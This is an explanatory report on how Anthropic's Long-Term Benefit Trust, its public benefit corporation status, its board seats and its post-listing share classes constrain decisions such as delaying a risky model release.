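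The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarized the MPower ruling by writing that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests. A court will defend directors who balance them. Directors must also consider the public, but nobody has a practical way to use that duty to obtain a particular result. Fried and Reiter (2026), who think structures like Anthropic's are risky for investors, likewise find in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that legal duties do not stop the people in charge of the mission from putting it ahead of profit.

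This freedom could even make a PBC bolder than an ordinary company. Yosifon imagines an AI developer with an environmental mission whose board accepts calamitous local damage from power generation because it expects AI to help the environment later. An ordinary company's stockholders could slow such a plan by threatening to sue, but a PBC's stockholders have less legal leverage. A board that shared the Anthropic founders' belief that leading on safety requires leading in the market could approve a fast release and sincerely record it as a decision for the public benefit.

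A charter can demand more than the statute does. OpenAI's, for instance, requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. A charter could also provide that a deliberate failure to balance counts as bad faith, which would expose directors to damages. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann 2024) compares the charters of all 19 PBCs that had ever been listed, excluding blank-cheque companies, with those of similar ordinary companies. Some PBC charters had several clauses that strengthened the commitment to the public benefit, some had none, and most fell in between. Companies whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to include such clauses, so Dammann thinks weak charters may partly reflect lawyers' inexperience.

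### Is the permission worth having?

Fisch and Solomon's main objection is that stockholders have the same control over a PBC as they have over other companies. They elect and remove the directors, vote on mergers and can end the company's PBC status, while the people the mission is meant to help can do none of this. Managers who are paid partly in shares also have good reason to watch the share price, which investors set. Fisch and Solomon conclude that a PBC will put its mission ahead of profit only as far as its stockholders want, and that a listed PBC will probably behave much like any other listed company.

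Defenders of the form reply that the law was one of the pressures towards profit, and that removing that pressure matters. *Benefit Corporations*, an ACC Docket article for company lawyers, says that capital markets and legal principles both push boards towards profit. Directors of an ordinary company who are uneasy about a profitable decision can tell themselves and everyone else that the law leaves them no choice, but directors of a PBC can't. A PBC director can also argue for a delay without the company's lawyer warning that the argument itself may be a breach of duty.

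Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, find that the MPower ruling gives boards "significant protection and flexibility". Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust, so she is not neutral, but the ruling supports her view. *A Strong First Step* (2025) defends public benefit corporation status for its effects outside court, arguing that it can help create a company culture around the mission and that the reporting duty gives companies that take it seriously a regular occasion to review their past decisions.

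Some evidence also suggests that PBC status attracts investors who want the mission. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, studied all Delaware PBCs and found that they raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations. Investment in them rises when venture firms raise funds with a social aim, and falls after states adopt policies against investing on social or environmental grounds. Stockholder control is less of a threat to a start-up if its backers share its purpose. This partly answers Fisch and Solomon, but less well after a listing, when anyone can buy the shares.

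The sceptics have the stronger argument when stockholders choose a PBC's whole board, a weakness that Anthropic's trust is meant to address. But the trust also needs PBC status, because directors chosen by the trustees would have much less freedom to act on the mission in an ordinary company.

Anthropic also treats PBC status as a backstop in case the Trust fails. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors could therefore still put safety first, but the new holder could replace any who wanted to, and a lawsuit would be unlikely to stop their successors.

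### Listed PBCs and the way out

Experience at other listed companies does not show whether PBC status alone can protect a mission from ordinary investors, because those companies had other protections. At Veeva, the first listed company to convert to a PBC, the founder and chief executive, Peter Gassner, held control through shares with extra votes. Fisch and Solomon also found some protection at the other three PBCs then on the market. Laureate Education had two classes of shares, while Lemonade and the food company Vital Farms had early investors with large stakes and boards that stockholders could replace only in stages.

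The online marketplace Etsy had less protection. It was a listed company, held a certificate for good social practice from the nonprofit B Lab and intended to become a PBC. After it missed its earnings targets, activist investors pressured it, and it gave up both the certificate and the plan to become a PBC. Fisch and Solomon blame the activists. CNA reports that Etsy said in 2017 that legal uncertainty about PBCs was one of its reasons. Both explanations may be true, and the MPower ruling has since removed some of the uncertainty.

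Listed PBCs have also disclosed little about how they balance purpose against profit. Yosifon cites Michael Dorff, who read several companies' regulatory filings for a 2024 book and found no meaningful account of how any board meant to do it. Reporting by unlisted benefit corporations in other states has been worse. Fisch and Solomon cite a Nevada count in which only one of 697 had posted the required report on its website. Such neglect would be harder to hide at a company as closely watched as Anthropic, but a report can meet Delaware's requirements and still leave out what a safety decision cost.

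A company can also stop being a PBC. Before the 2020 amendments, this required the approval of two-thirds of the shares, so holders of slightly more than a third could block it. A simple majority is now enough unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The same change made it easier to become a PBC. The amendments also abolished a right in Delaware's original act that let stockholders who opposed a company's conversion into a PBC have a court value their shares and be bought out.

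The AI company xAI used this kind of exit. It started as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of the form, and later gave up the status. In Delaware too, the people the stated benefit is meant to help have no vote on such a decision.

Delaware requires the board to approve the change before stockholders vote on it. In most PBCs this is a weak safeguard, since a majority of stockholders can elect directors who will approve it. Anthropic's investors would first have to overcome any opposition from the trustees, who choose most of the directors.

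## How a purpose trust works and who controls its trustees

The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors hold that power under trust law, which differs from company law. In an ordinary trust, someone gives property to a trustee, who legally owns it but must use it for someone else, the beneficiary. For example, a woman might leave $1 million with a bank to pay for her grandson's education. The bank decides how to invest the money and when to pay it out, but if it spends the money on itself, the grandson can sue.

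A purpose trust has no beneficiary. Its trustee must use the trust's property to achieve a stated aim. In Anthropic's case, the property is a single Class T share. The pseudonymous LessWrong user loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the Trust held 1,000 such shares until a charter amendment in September 2026 merged them into one.

### Trusts that nobody could enforce

English and American courts long refused to uphold most purpose trusts. In the leading case, *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left money to the bishop for whatever objects of benevolence and liberality he approved. The bishop was willing to spend it that way, but the court gave it to her relatives. The judge reasoned that a court must be able to control a trustee, which requires somebody with the right to complain and a purpose definite enough to tell whether the trustee is following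 it. Judges later worried that such trusts would tie up property for ever. They tolerated a few small ones, such as those for the care of a grave or a pet, which a willing trustee could carry out but nobody could enforce.

Charitable trusts were the main exception. A trust for the relief of poverty needs no named beneficiaries, because a state's attorney general can sue the trustees on the public's behalf. Attorneys general also supervise charitable corporations, which is why those of California and Delaware could negotiate with OpenAI in 2025 over its nonprofit's control of the company. No attorney general supervises Anthropic's Trust in this way. The Trust probably could not have been a charity, because a charity must serve only the public, and the Trust's purpose includes the stockholders' financial interests.

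Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code removed the old obstacle by permitting purpose trusts that are not charitable, and the document that creates the trust can name people to enforce it. Many other states end such trusts after 21 years, but Delaware lets them run indefinitely. A purpose trust also holds the voting shares of the clothing company Patagonia, whereas the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey is charitable.

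Anthropic describes its Trust as a purpose trust under Delaware's common law, the law judges make through their decisions, but its lawyers cite the statute. The two descriptions are consistent because an agreement created the Trust and judge-made rules govern most of the trustees' duties, while the statute makes a trust without beneficiaries valid. Anthropic could instead have used a statutory trust, a business entity created by a public filing. A common-law trust needs no filing, so the public had no automatic way to see the terms.

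### Seats, terms and successors

The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. According to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the Trust, the sitting trustees have since chosen their successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. A Delaware trust company also serves as administrative trustee, but its narrow powers exist mainly to keep the Trust under Delaware's law and courts.

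The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views before appointing anyone, but the company cannot veto an appointment. Still, trustees who depend on management for information would probably hesitate to appoint someone the chief executive strongly opposed. Candidates also meet the founders. When Richard Fontaine joined, he said in Anthropic's announcement that his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and with the Trust's team had persuaded him that the company took the dangers seriously.

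Trustees serve one-year terms, which the designers chose so that the trustees would frequently reassess one another. The terms are evidently renewable, because the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has served since 2023. The other trustees can quickly remove a lazy colleague by declining to renew the appointment, but they can drop a troublesome one just as easily. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, by contrast, serve 14-year terms because a governor who expects to stay that long can make unpopular decisions.

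The trustees may ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. In a dispute over a model's release, the trustees could therefore ask for the safety results and probably for help interpreting them.

### A purpose that does not put safety first

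The Trust has the same purpose as the company. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly strikes the three-way balance that the law already requires of its directors, and this purpose doesn't rank safety above money either. A trustee who ignored either the stockholders or humanity would depart from it. In the six-month delay example, the trustees could therefore choose directors who would wait or who would release the model at once.

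Anthropic expected the trustees to pay special attention to disasters. In 2023 it said that the Trust would mostly leave ordinary commercial strategy alone and focus on long-range issues. For example, the Trust could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting being first to market "above all other objectives". But this was a forecast of how trustees would use their discretion. A trust agreement could have gone further and required them to consider only safety when a model might cause a catastrophe, much as OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters.

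There is a case for the broader purpose. If trustees had to consider only safety while directors had to balance three interests, directors could lose their seats for doing what the law requires. Investors would also have had less reason to accept the Trust. But with the broader purpose, outsiders cannot easily tell when the trustees have failed, which was one of the judges' old objections to purpose trusts.

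### Who can take the trustees to court

A purpose trust needs someone to enforce it. Morley and his co-authors say the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic itself and to groups of its stockholders that have held a large enough part of the company for long enough. The designers did not give the required percentage or period in 2023.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had obtained copies of Anthropic's charters, suspected a loophole in the power of investors, and of the company the Trust supervises, to sue the trustees. The Trust exists to resist investors when safety costs them money. In *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) was more worried about stockholders' separate and apparent power to overrule or abolish the Trust. He later became less concerned about the power to sue, after someone independent of Anthropic told him that such clauses are normal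 in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules, though he had not verified this.

The right to enforce a trust does not let stockholders run it, and a court would not normally replace the trustees' honest judgement with the stockholders'. Investors could sue if a trustee secretly accepted Anthropic shares, but they would have a much weaker case if they merely disliked a director the trustees had chosen.

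The designers present the right to enforce the trust as a check on the independence of trustees who choose their own successors, have no beneficiaries, and would otherwise answer to nobody. The minimum holding period should also keep out speculators who buy shares only to sue. Delaware requires an enforcer, but that does not explain why the enforcers had to be the company and its investors. The agreement could apparently also have named a university or a panel of safety researchers.

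Trustees have more reason to fear a lawsuit for doing too much about safety than for doing too little. If they filled the board with people who had promised never to release another model, stockholders could argue that the company was no longer balancing their interests against its mission, and would have a strong reason to sue. If the trustees approved whomever the chief executive suggested and never asked for a safety report, they might also be in breach of their duties, but the public could not sue them and most investors would not want to. Some long-standing stockholders, such as founders and employees, do care about safety and might sue.

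Anthropic has the right to sue the trustees, but its board would normally decide whether to bring the case, and the trustees elect most of the board. A group of large investors is therefore more likely to sue than the company is.

### More than three years of secrecy

Between 2023 and October 2026, outsiders had to rely on such descriptions because Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman objected that the company kept citing the Trust as a reason to expect it to put safety over profit, while withholding the document that would let people check. He could think of little reason for the secrecy except that the details would look bad.

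On 7 October 2026, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might require the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. As late as 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the Trust opaque and its rules undisclosed.

Anthropic released the agreement four days later. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the company filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to its registration statement. Rijo's overview of the exhibits also lists a stockholders' agreement but mentions no document called a voting agreement. Stein-Perlman's complaint about secrecy no longer applies, though Anthropic published the agreement only when it was preparing to sell shares to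 the public.

### The trustees since 2023

Nine people have served as trustees, and only Shah remains from the original five.

| Trustee | Position on joining | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
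| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, the development charity Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
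| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | October 2026 | Still serving |

Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Bahl's and Robinson's terms ended. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. One seat was still empty when Stubbs joined.

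The Trust has not had five trustees since December 2023, and from April 2024 to June 2025 it had three. Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees when Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Jay Kreps to the board and, a year later, Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The Trust keeps its vote when there are vacancies, but each remaining trustee has more influence over how it is used and who the new trustees are.

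### Good governance or AI safety?

Christiano was the only trustee whose main work was technical research on AI safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees cover the other three. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in the newsletter thezvi that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

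Anthropic has given a reason for each recent choice. It appointed Fontaine because advanced AI increasingly affects national security. Shah welcomed Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, for understanding AI's role in competition between countries. Anthropic (2026) added that Cuéllar had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models. Bernanke was to help with AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs's record of following the evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field.

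These qualifications suit the job, since a trustee mainly chooses directors, which takes good judgement of people and the nerve to refuse a chief executive. Bernanke's experience in 2008 also has some bearing on safety, because a banking crisis is a rare disaster that mostly hurts outsiders. Anthropic listed systemic risk from banks as an externality in 2023. The trustees are not necessarily complacent about AI, either. Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

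Mowshowitz is nevertheless right about the membership. None of Anthropic's reasons concerns the ability to judge whether a particular model is safe. In the six-month example, staff would probably disagree about the numbers themselves, with some putting the risk at 3% and others at 0.3%. Trustees without a specialist among them would have to rely on Anthropic's own experts or find outside ones. The problem already arises in milder form with Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses the company's progress on five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and closes with a commentary from the Trust. Appointing a safety researcher to the empty seat would largely answer the criticism.

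### Trustees with nothing to gain

According to Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment, trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, take no part of its profits, and are paid only for their time and service. The reason is that a trustee without a stake loses no money if a safety decision lowers the share price. At the close on 4 December 2026, 0.01% of the company was worth about $166 million, so a 10% fall would have cost a trustee with that stake nearly $17 million.

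But the trustees gain nothing from a delay either. Replacing directors to force one would take a lot of time, start a public fight with the founders, and might lead to a lawsuit. If no disaster followed, nobody could prove that the delay had prevented one, while everyone could see the lost revenue. Trustees who did nothing would avoid all this, and if a disaster came, management would take most of the blame. Anthropic argued in 2023 that directors who answer to the Trust have better incentives than directors who answer only to stockholders, but this doesn't explain what gives the trustees good incentives.

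Trustees' main motives for acting are probably conscience and reputation. People like Bernanke do not need the work, and they would not want to be remembered for doing nothing as a catastrophe approached. They are therefore probably willing to act in an obvious emergency. These motives protect less well against a series of small compromises, none of which would damage a trustee's reputation.

Cuéllar's move also exposes a gap in the rule against financial stakes. A trustee may not own any part of Anthropic while in office but can take a senior job there afterward. Any trustee who hopes for such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with management, though nothing suggests that the prospect influenced Cuéllar, who had served for about seven months. Governments often make officials wait a year or more before they work for a company they supervised, but no such rule kept Cuéllar from joining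 Anthropic directly from the Trust.

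## How the trust elects a majority of the board

The Class T share gives the trustees the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, known as Class T directors. It generally carries no other vote, so the trustees can pursue their aims for the company only through the directors they elect.

### From the trustees' vote to a company decision

Only the board can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit points out in its summary of the prospectus that the Trust cannot.

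Suppose Amodei wants to release a new model now and the trustees want the six-month delay. They can first tell him so, since they advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks, according to Kahn. If he disagrees, they can ask the directors to order the delay. If the directors refuse, the trustees can remove some of them and elect others. The new directors then need a majority of the whole board to order the delay, and to dismiss Amodei if he ignores the order.

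Each step takes time, and Amodei could release the model in the meantime. Trustees who took this possibility seriously would keep a list of people ready to join the board at short notice.

The trustees cannot order a safety test, block a product or veto a merger. The Class T share generally carries no vote on a merger. But Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger before stockholders vote on it, so directors who share the trustees' view can stop the merger if they hold a majority of the board.

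### Five days' notice

Anthropic must notify the trustees before it takes certain steps that could change the company. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), a post in Zach Stein-Perlman's newsletter, reports that from July 2024 the charter required the company to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock that carried half or more of the votes. loops found that the September 2026 charter also requires notice to the Trust before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model.

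Five days is enough if the trustees have replacement directors ready, but probably not if they still have to find them. The 50% threshold is also high, since it would cover a takeover but not the sale of a 30% stake to one powerful partner. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though it said it didn't know how much trouble this would cause the company.

In a dispute over a release, the trustees would get more help from a promise Anthropic had made by 2024 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to comments under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that quote the policy, Anthropic promised to share the results of its capability tests promptly with the board and the Trust, and to send both a quarterly report on how well it was carrying out the policy, including any failures. This promise was easier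 to change than a right attached to the Class T share, because it was company policy. But it would let the trustees learn of a 3% risk of disaster while they could still act on it.

### From one seat of five to four of seven

The Trust started with the right to elect one of five directors, which was to increase to two and then three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives two reasons for the gradual start. The company wanted to be able to correct an experimental structure, and it thought a young company works best when few people have to agree. The company expected checks to matter more as it grew and affected more outsiders.

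A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the charter's rule for the Trust's final increase in board seats, from two to three. The Trust would get its majority on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first.

According to AI Lab Watch, the Trust became entitled to its second seat in July 2024 and its third in November 2024. Counting back eight months from November puts the fundraising milestone in March 2024, less than a year after the Series C round. Fundraising therefore brought the Trust's majority forward by about 30 months. The rule sensibly gave the Trust more power as the company came to depend on larger sums from investors.

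By April 2026 the board had seven members. The Trust was entitled to elect four of them, or 57% of the seats, down from 60%.

### Slow appointments

The Trust has been much slower to fill its seats than to gain them.

| Date | Seats the Trust could fill | Directors it had chosen |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, the planned date of its first election | 1 of 5 | None |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | Jay Kreps |
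| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Kreps |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Kreps |
| May 2025 | 3 of 5 | Kreps, Reed Hastings |
| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps, Hastings, Vas Narasimhan, probably Chris Liddell |
| Late May 2026 | 4 of 7 | Hastings, Narasimhan, probably Liddell |

Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment eight months after the planned date. On the same day it announced that Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was leaving the board, so the board stayed at four people instead of growing to five. Commenters under *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had expected a fifth director, and one wished somebody focused on safety had replaced Muehlhauser. Another suspected that Anthropic had timed the news to answer the post's criticism, though others thought the timing was a coincidence.

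The delay after November 2024 is harder to excuse. The trustees could then have elected a majority, but for the next six months Kreps was their only appointee, on a board with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' representative. Anthropic did not announce a majority of Trust-appointed directors until April 2026, 17 months after the Trust gained the right to elect one. That majority ended less than six weeks later, when Kreps resigned on 22 May, presumably over a conflict of interest, according to loops. As of 7 October, the Trust had not replaced him.

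The difficulty of finding a good director does not fully explain the 17-month delay, because the trustees had known the likely date of their majority well in advance. Candidates may have to sell shares in competitors or leave other posts, a poor choice could do more harm than an empty seat, and there were only three trustees for most of this period. A more likely explanation is that the trustees were content with how management was running the company and saw no hurry. If so, the delay is weak evidence that the Trust lacked power and stronger evidence that the trustees felt little need to use it.

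The makeup of the majority in April 2026 is also in some doubt. Anthropic named all seven directors in its announcement but did not say which four the Trust had appointed. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan account for three, and loops infers that the fourth was Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, because the Amodeis and Razavi fill the seats that belong to other stockholders. Commenters under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* think it was more likely Daniela Amodei. Stein-Perlman believed that her seat had passed from the common stockholders to the Trust in November 2024 and that the trustees had left her in it.

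Both accounts may be correct for different dates. The five-seat board had one seat for common stockholders and the seven-seat board has two, so her seat could have belonged to the Trust for a while and then returned to the common stockholders. But if the commenters are right about April 2026, the majority that Anthropic announced included the company's president.

### The 61% rule

Before the listing, even four loyal directors could not have decided everything. According to loops, charters before September 2026 required extra approval, from either 61% of the directors or the investors' own director, for some matters set out in a private agreement with investors.

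Four of seven directors is 57%, so the Trust's four appointees would have needed one more vote to pass a matter on the list. Razavi's vote would have satisfied the rule because she represented the investors, and a vote from either of the Amodeis would have raised the total to 71%. The other three directors were not a majority, so the Trust's appointees could block a matter on their own. On the five-seat board, three Trust appointees would have made up 60%, just short of the 61% threshold, which was probably chosen with this in mind.

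How much this weakened the Trust depends on what was on the list, which outsiders could not see. If the list included dismissing the chief executive, the Trust's directors could have removed Amodei only with the help of Razavi, Amodei's sister or Amodei himself. If it covered only matters such as issuing new shares, the rule just protected the investors' money. The September 2026 charter no longer contained the rule, though loops thought the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

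Kreps's resignation left six directors, of whom the Trust had elected three if loops is right about Liddell. The September charter lets the chief executive break a tied board vote unless he has a conflict of interest. Amodei could therefore have decided a three-to-three vote over delaying a model. He could not have broken a tie on a motion to dismiss him, but the motion would have failed anyway, because it would have needed the support of more than half the directors.

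### The seventh seat after the listing

The listing changed the board again. The Associated Press, in its report for Boston 25 News, describes seven seats that fall into three groups:

- The Trust elects and removes three directors on its own.
- Other stockholders elect three. The founders can choose all of these, because their Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes.
- The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

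The prospectus's own wording seems to give the Trust more power. In the passage the Associated Press quotes, the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who together form a majority of the board. NDTV Profit and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) also report that the Trust can elect and remove a majority, and neither mentions a committee's consent. The accounts are compatible if the seventh director is a Class T director subject to a special condition, which would explain the word "generally". The evidence for that condition is the Associated Press's reading of the filing.

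Consider a vote on the six-month delay in which the Trust's three directors want to wait and the other stockholders' three want to release.

| The seventh director | Votes to wait | Votes to release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the Trust's three | 4 | 3 | The board orders the delay |
| Sides with the other three | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| Abstains, or the seat is empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides, if the September tie-break still applies |

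If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees cannot elect a replacement unless the committee agrees, because it can block the removal. Replacing their own three directors would not help, since they would still lose by one vote. If removal, like appointment, has to start with the Trust, the same rule protects a seventh director who sides with the trustees, because the founders could not remove that director without the Trust.

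The founders cannot put an ally in the seat unless the trustees nominate one. But if the two sides fail to agree, the seat stays empty and the vote is three to three, which favors management. Amodei could break a tied vote on a product if his power to do so survived the listing, and he would keep his job if a vote to dismiss him tied. The trustees therefore have more reason than the founders to compromise on a candidate.

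Control of the nominating committee therefore matters. KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei sits on it. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic is a controlled company. Boards usually appoint their own committees, so four directors might be able to change this one, unless the charter or the company's agreement with the founders fixes its membership. The Trust would still need the seventh director's vote to do this.

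Before the listing, the Trust could elect four of the seven directors without anyone's consent. Afterwards it could elect only three that way, if the Associated Press is right. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the AP that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority". The Trust still chooses most of the board in the sense that no Class T director can join without its support. But it can no longer change the board's majority whenever it wants, and its power over management came mainly from the threat to do so.

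### The safety and risk committee

The directors also divide some of their work among committees. KSL.com names Narasimhan and Liddell as members of a safety and risk committee. Such a committee can spend a day on test results that the full board might discuss for half an hour, and can question the people who ran the tests.

Narasimhan's background suits this work. Anthropic noted when he joined that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. He is used to products that wait years for tests, because a drug company cannot sell a medicine until a regulator has examined the evidence. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they have to rely on others to judge whether a model's tests measured the right dangers.

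Hastings is the lead independent director, a role that usually involves running discussions among directors who do not work for the company. The role matters somewhat at Anthropic because its president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs the board, as Financial Express reports. If Hastings and the committee both favoured a delay, the founders would find it awkward to overrule them but could do so with the seventh director's vote.

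### Why a director may disagree with the trustees

The directors the Trust elects don't have to vote as the trustees would like, though the counts so far have assumed that they do. Under Delaware law, directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, and must use their own judgement. A director who promised the trustees to support every delay would be breaking those duties. The balancing duty also requires directors to consider the stockholders' financial interests.

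Directors may disagree with the trustees for good reasons. A director who has spent hours with the safety team may have learned that the extra tests would lower the risk of disaster by only a tenth of a percentage point, while the trustees are still relying on an earlier estimate of two points. Directors may also disagree for worse reasons. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan had all run large companies, and that experience may make directors sympathize with a chief executive whose board is interfering. Directors, unlike the trustees, may own Anthropic shares, and they meet the managers far more often than they meet the trustees.

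The trustees can refuse to re-elect a director, but only after the director has voted, and a director with another job, such as a successful chief executive, may not mind losing the seat. The trustees' best chance to influence a decision is therefore when they choose the director, long before anyone knows what the decision will be. They should ask candidates what evidence would persuade them to stop a profitable release.

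### Why trustees and directors are different people

Anthropic could have avoided this problem by putting the trustees on the board. OpenAI used overlapping boards, so the people responsible for its mission could act directly. In its 2023 account, Anthropic said it expected the board to make the important decisions and the trustees to hold a majority of the directors accountable.

One argument for keeping trustees off the board is that they can judge decisions better if they did not make them. A trustee who had voted as a director to release a model would find it hard to admit later that the release was reckless. Trustees on the board would also owe a director's duties to stockholders, and they would need to understand contracts, chips and accounts as well as the public interest. If the two bodies are separate, the Trust can choose trustees for their independence and directors for their business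 experience.

Separation also makes a hasty dismissal less likely. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and how he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Anthropic's trustees could not act that abruptly, because they would first have to persuade directors or replace them. That would give everyone a chance to notice a mistake and management a chance to respond.

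Fried and Reiter warn that people who guard a company's mission may do too much as well as too little. The two-stage arrangement makes it less likely that the trustees do too much by making every intervention harder, including justified ones. It also means that the trustees learn second-hand what happens in the boardroom. They could partly remedy this by sending one trustee to board meetings as a non-voting observer, who would hear the safety team's evidence at the same time as the directors and could warn the other trustees before a model was released.

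## The founders' share and the other share classes after the stock market listing

*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that trustees already often attend Anthropic's board meetings. But the trustees have no say over who owns the company's ordinary shares, which anyone has been able to buy since 19 November 2026.

### What changes when anyone can buy shares

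Private companies usually restrict the resale of their shares, so they know who their stockholders are. After a listing, an investor who bought in 2023 and liked the safety mission can sell to a hedge fund that considers that mission a waste of money.

The hedge fund might be an activist, an investor that buys a small stake and campaigns to change how the company is run. It can propose its own candidates for the board and ask other stockholders to vote for them. If enough large funds support it, it can win without owning a majority of the shares. If the company then cuts costs and the share price rises, the activist can sell its stake. Under this kind of pressure, Etsy gave up its plan to become a PBC.

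If a bidder for all of Anthropic offered a 30% premium over the 4 December close of $126, stockholders would gain nearly $38 a share. A stockholder who refused for the sake of the mission would give up that money, while most of the benefit would go to other people. Hardly anyone could buy Anthropic at its market value of $1.66 trillion. But if the shares fell by 90%, the price with the same premium would be about $216 billion, which several technology companies could afford.

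The Trust's Class T share already makes it hard for activists and bidders to win a majority of the board. But stockholders still elect the other directors and vote on mergers and most charter changes. Anthropic seems to have been prepared at first to leave those votes to the public. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the prospectus and finds that the first had no founders' share and that Anthropic added it in a later draft.

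### The five classes

Anthropic calls its share structure "novel" on the cover of the prospectus. It has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits | Conversion or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but no more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Full | None |
| N | Business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
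| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None | No expiry date |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general stockholder matters | None | Ends some time after fewer than three founders remain |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None | Ends with Class F |

Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends "in the foreseeable future", the Los Angeles Times notes, so for now Class A stockholders can make money only by selling their shares for more than they paid.

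Class N shares give large partners a full financial stake but no vote. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) names Amazon and Google among the holders and reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund. Amazon and Google also supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and Google sells a rival model, so both might have their own reasons to influence Anthropic's decisions.

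Class N is probably very large. According to Financial Express, each founder holds about 3.2% of Class A after the listing, which implies about 7.4 billion Class A shares. Anthropic's market value implies about 13.2 billion shares outstanding, so more than 40% of them are presumably Class N. When partners sell their Class N shares, those shares gain votes, which reduces the voting weight of every other Class A share but doesn't change the founders' 50.1%.

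Zvi Mowshowitz explains in thezvi that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares the employee has pledged to charity. Employees who have pledged the most therefore have the most say on the few matters Class E covers, such as changes to the Trust.

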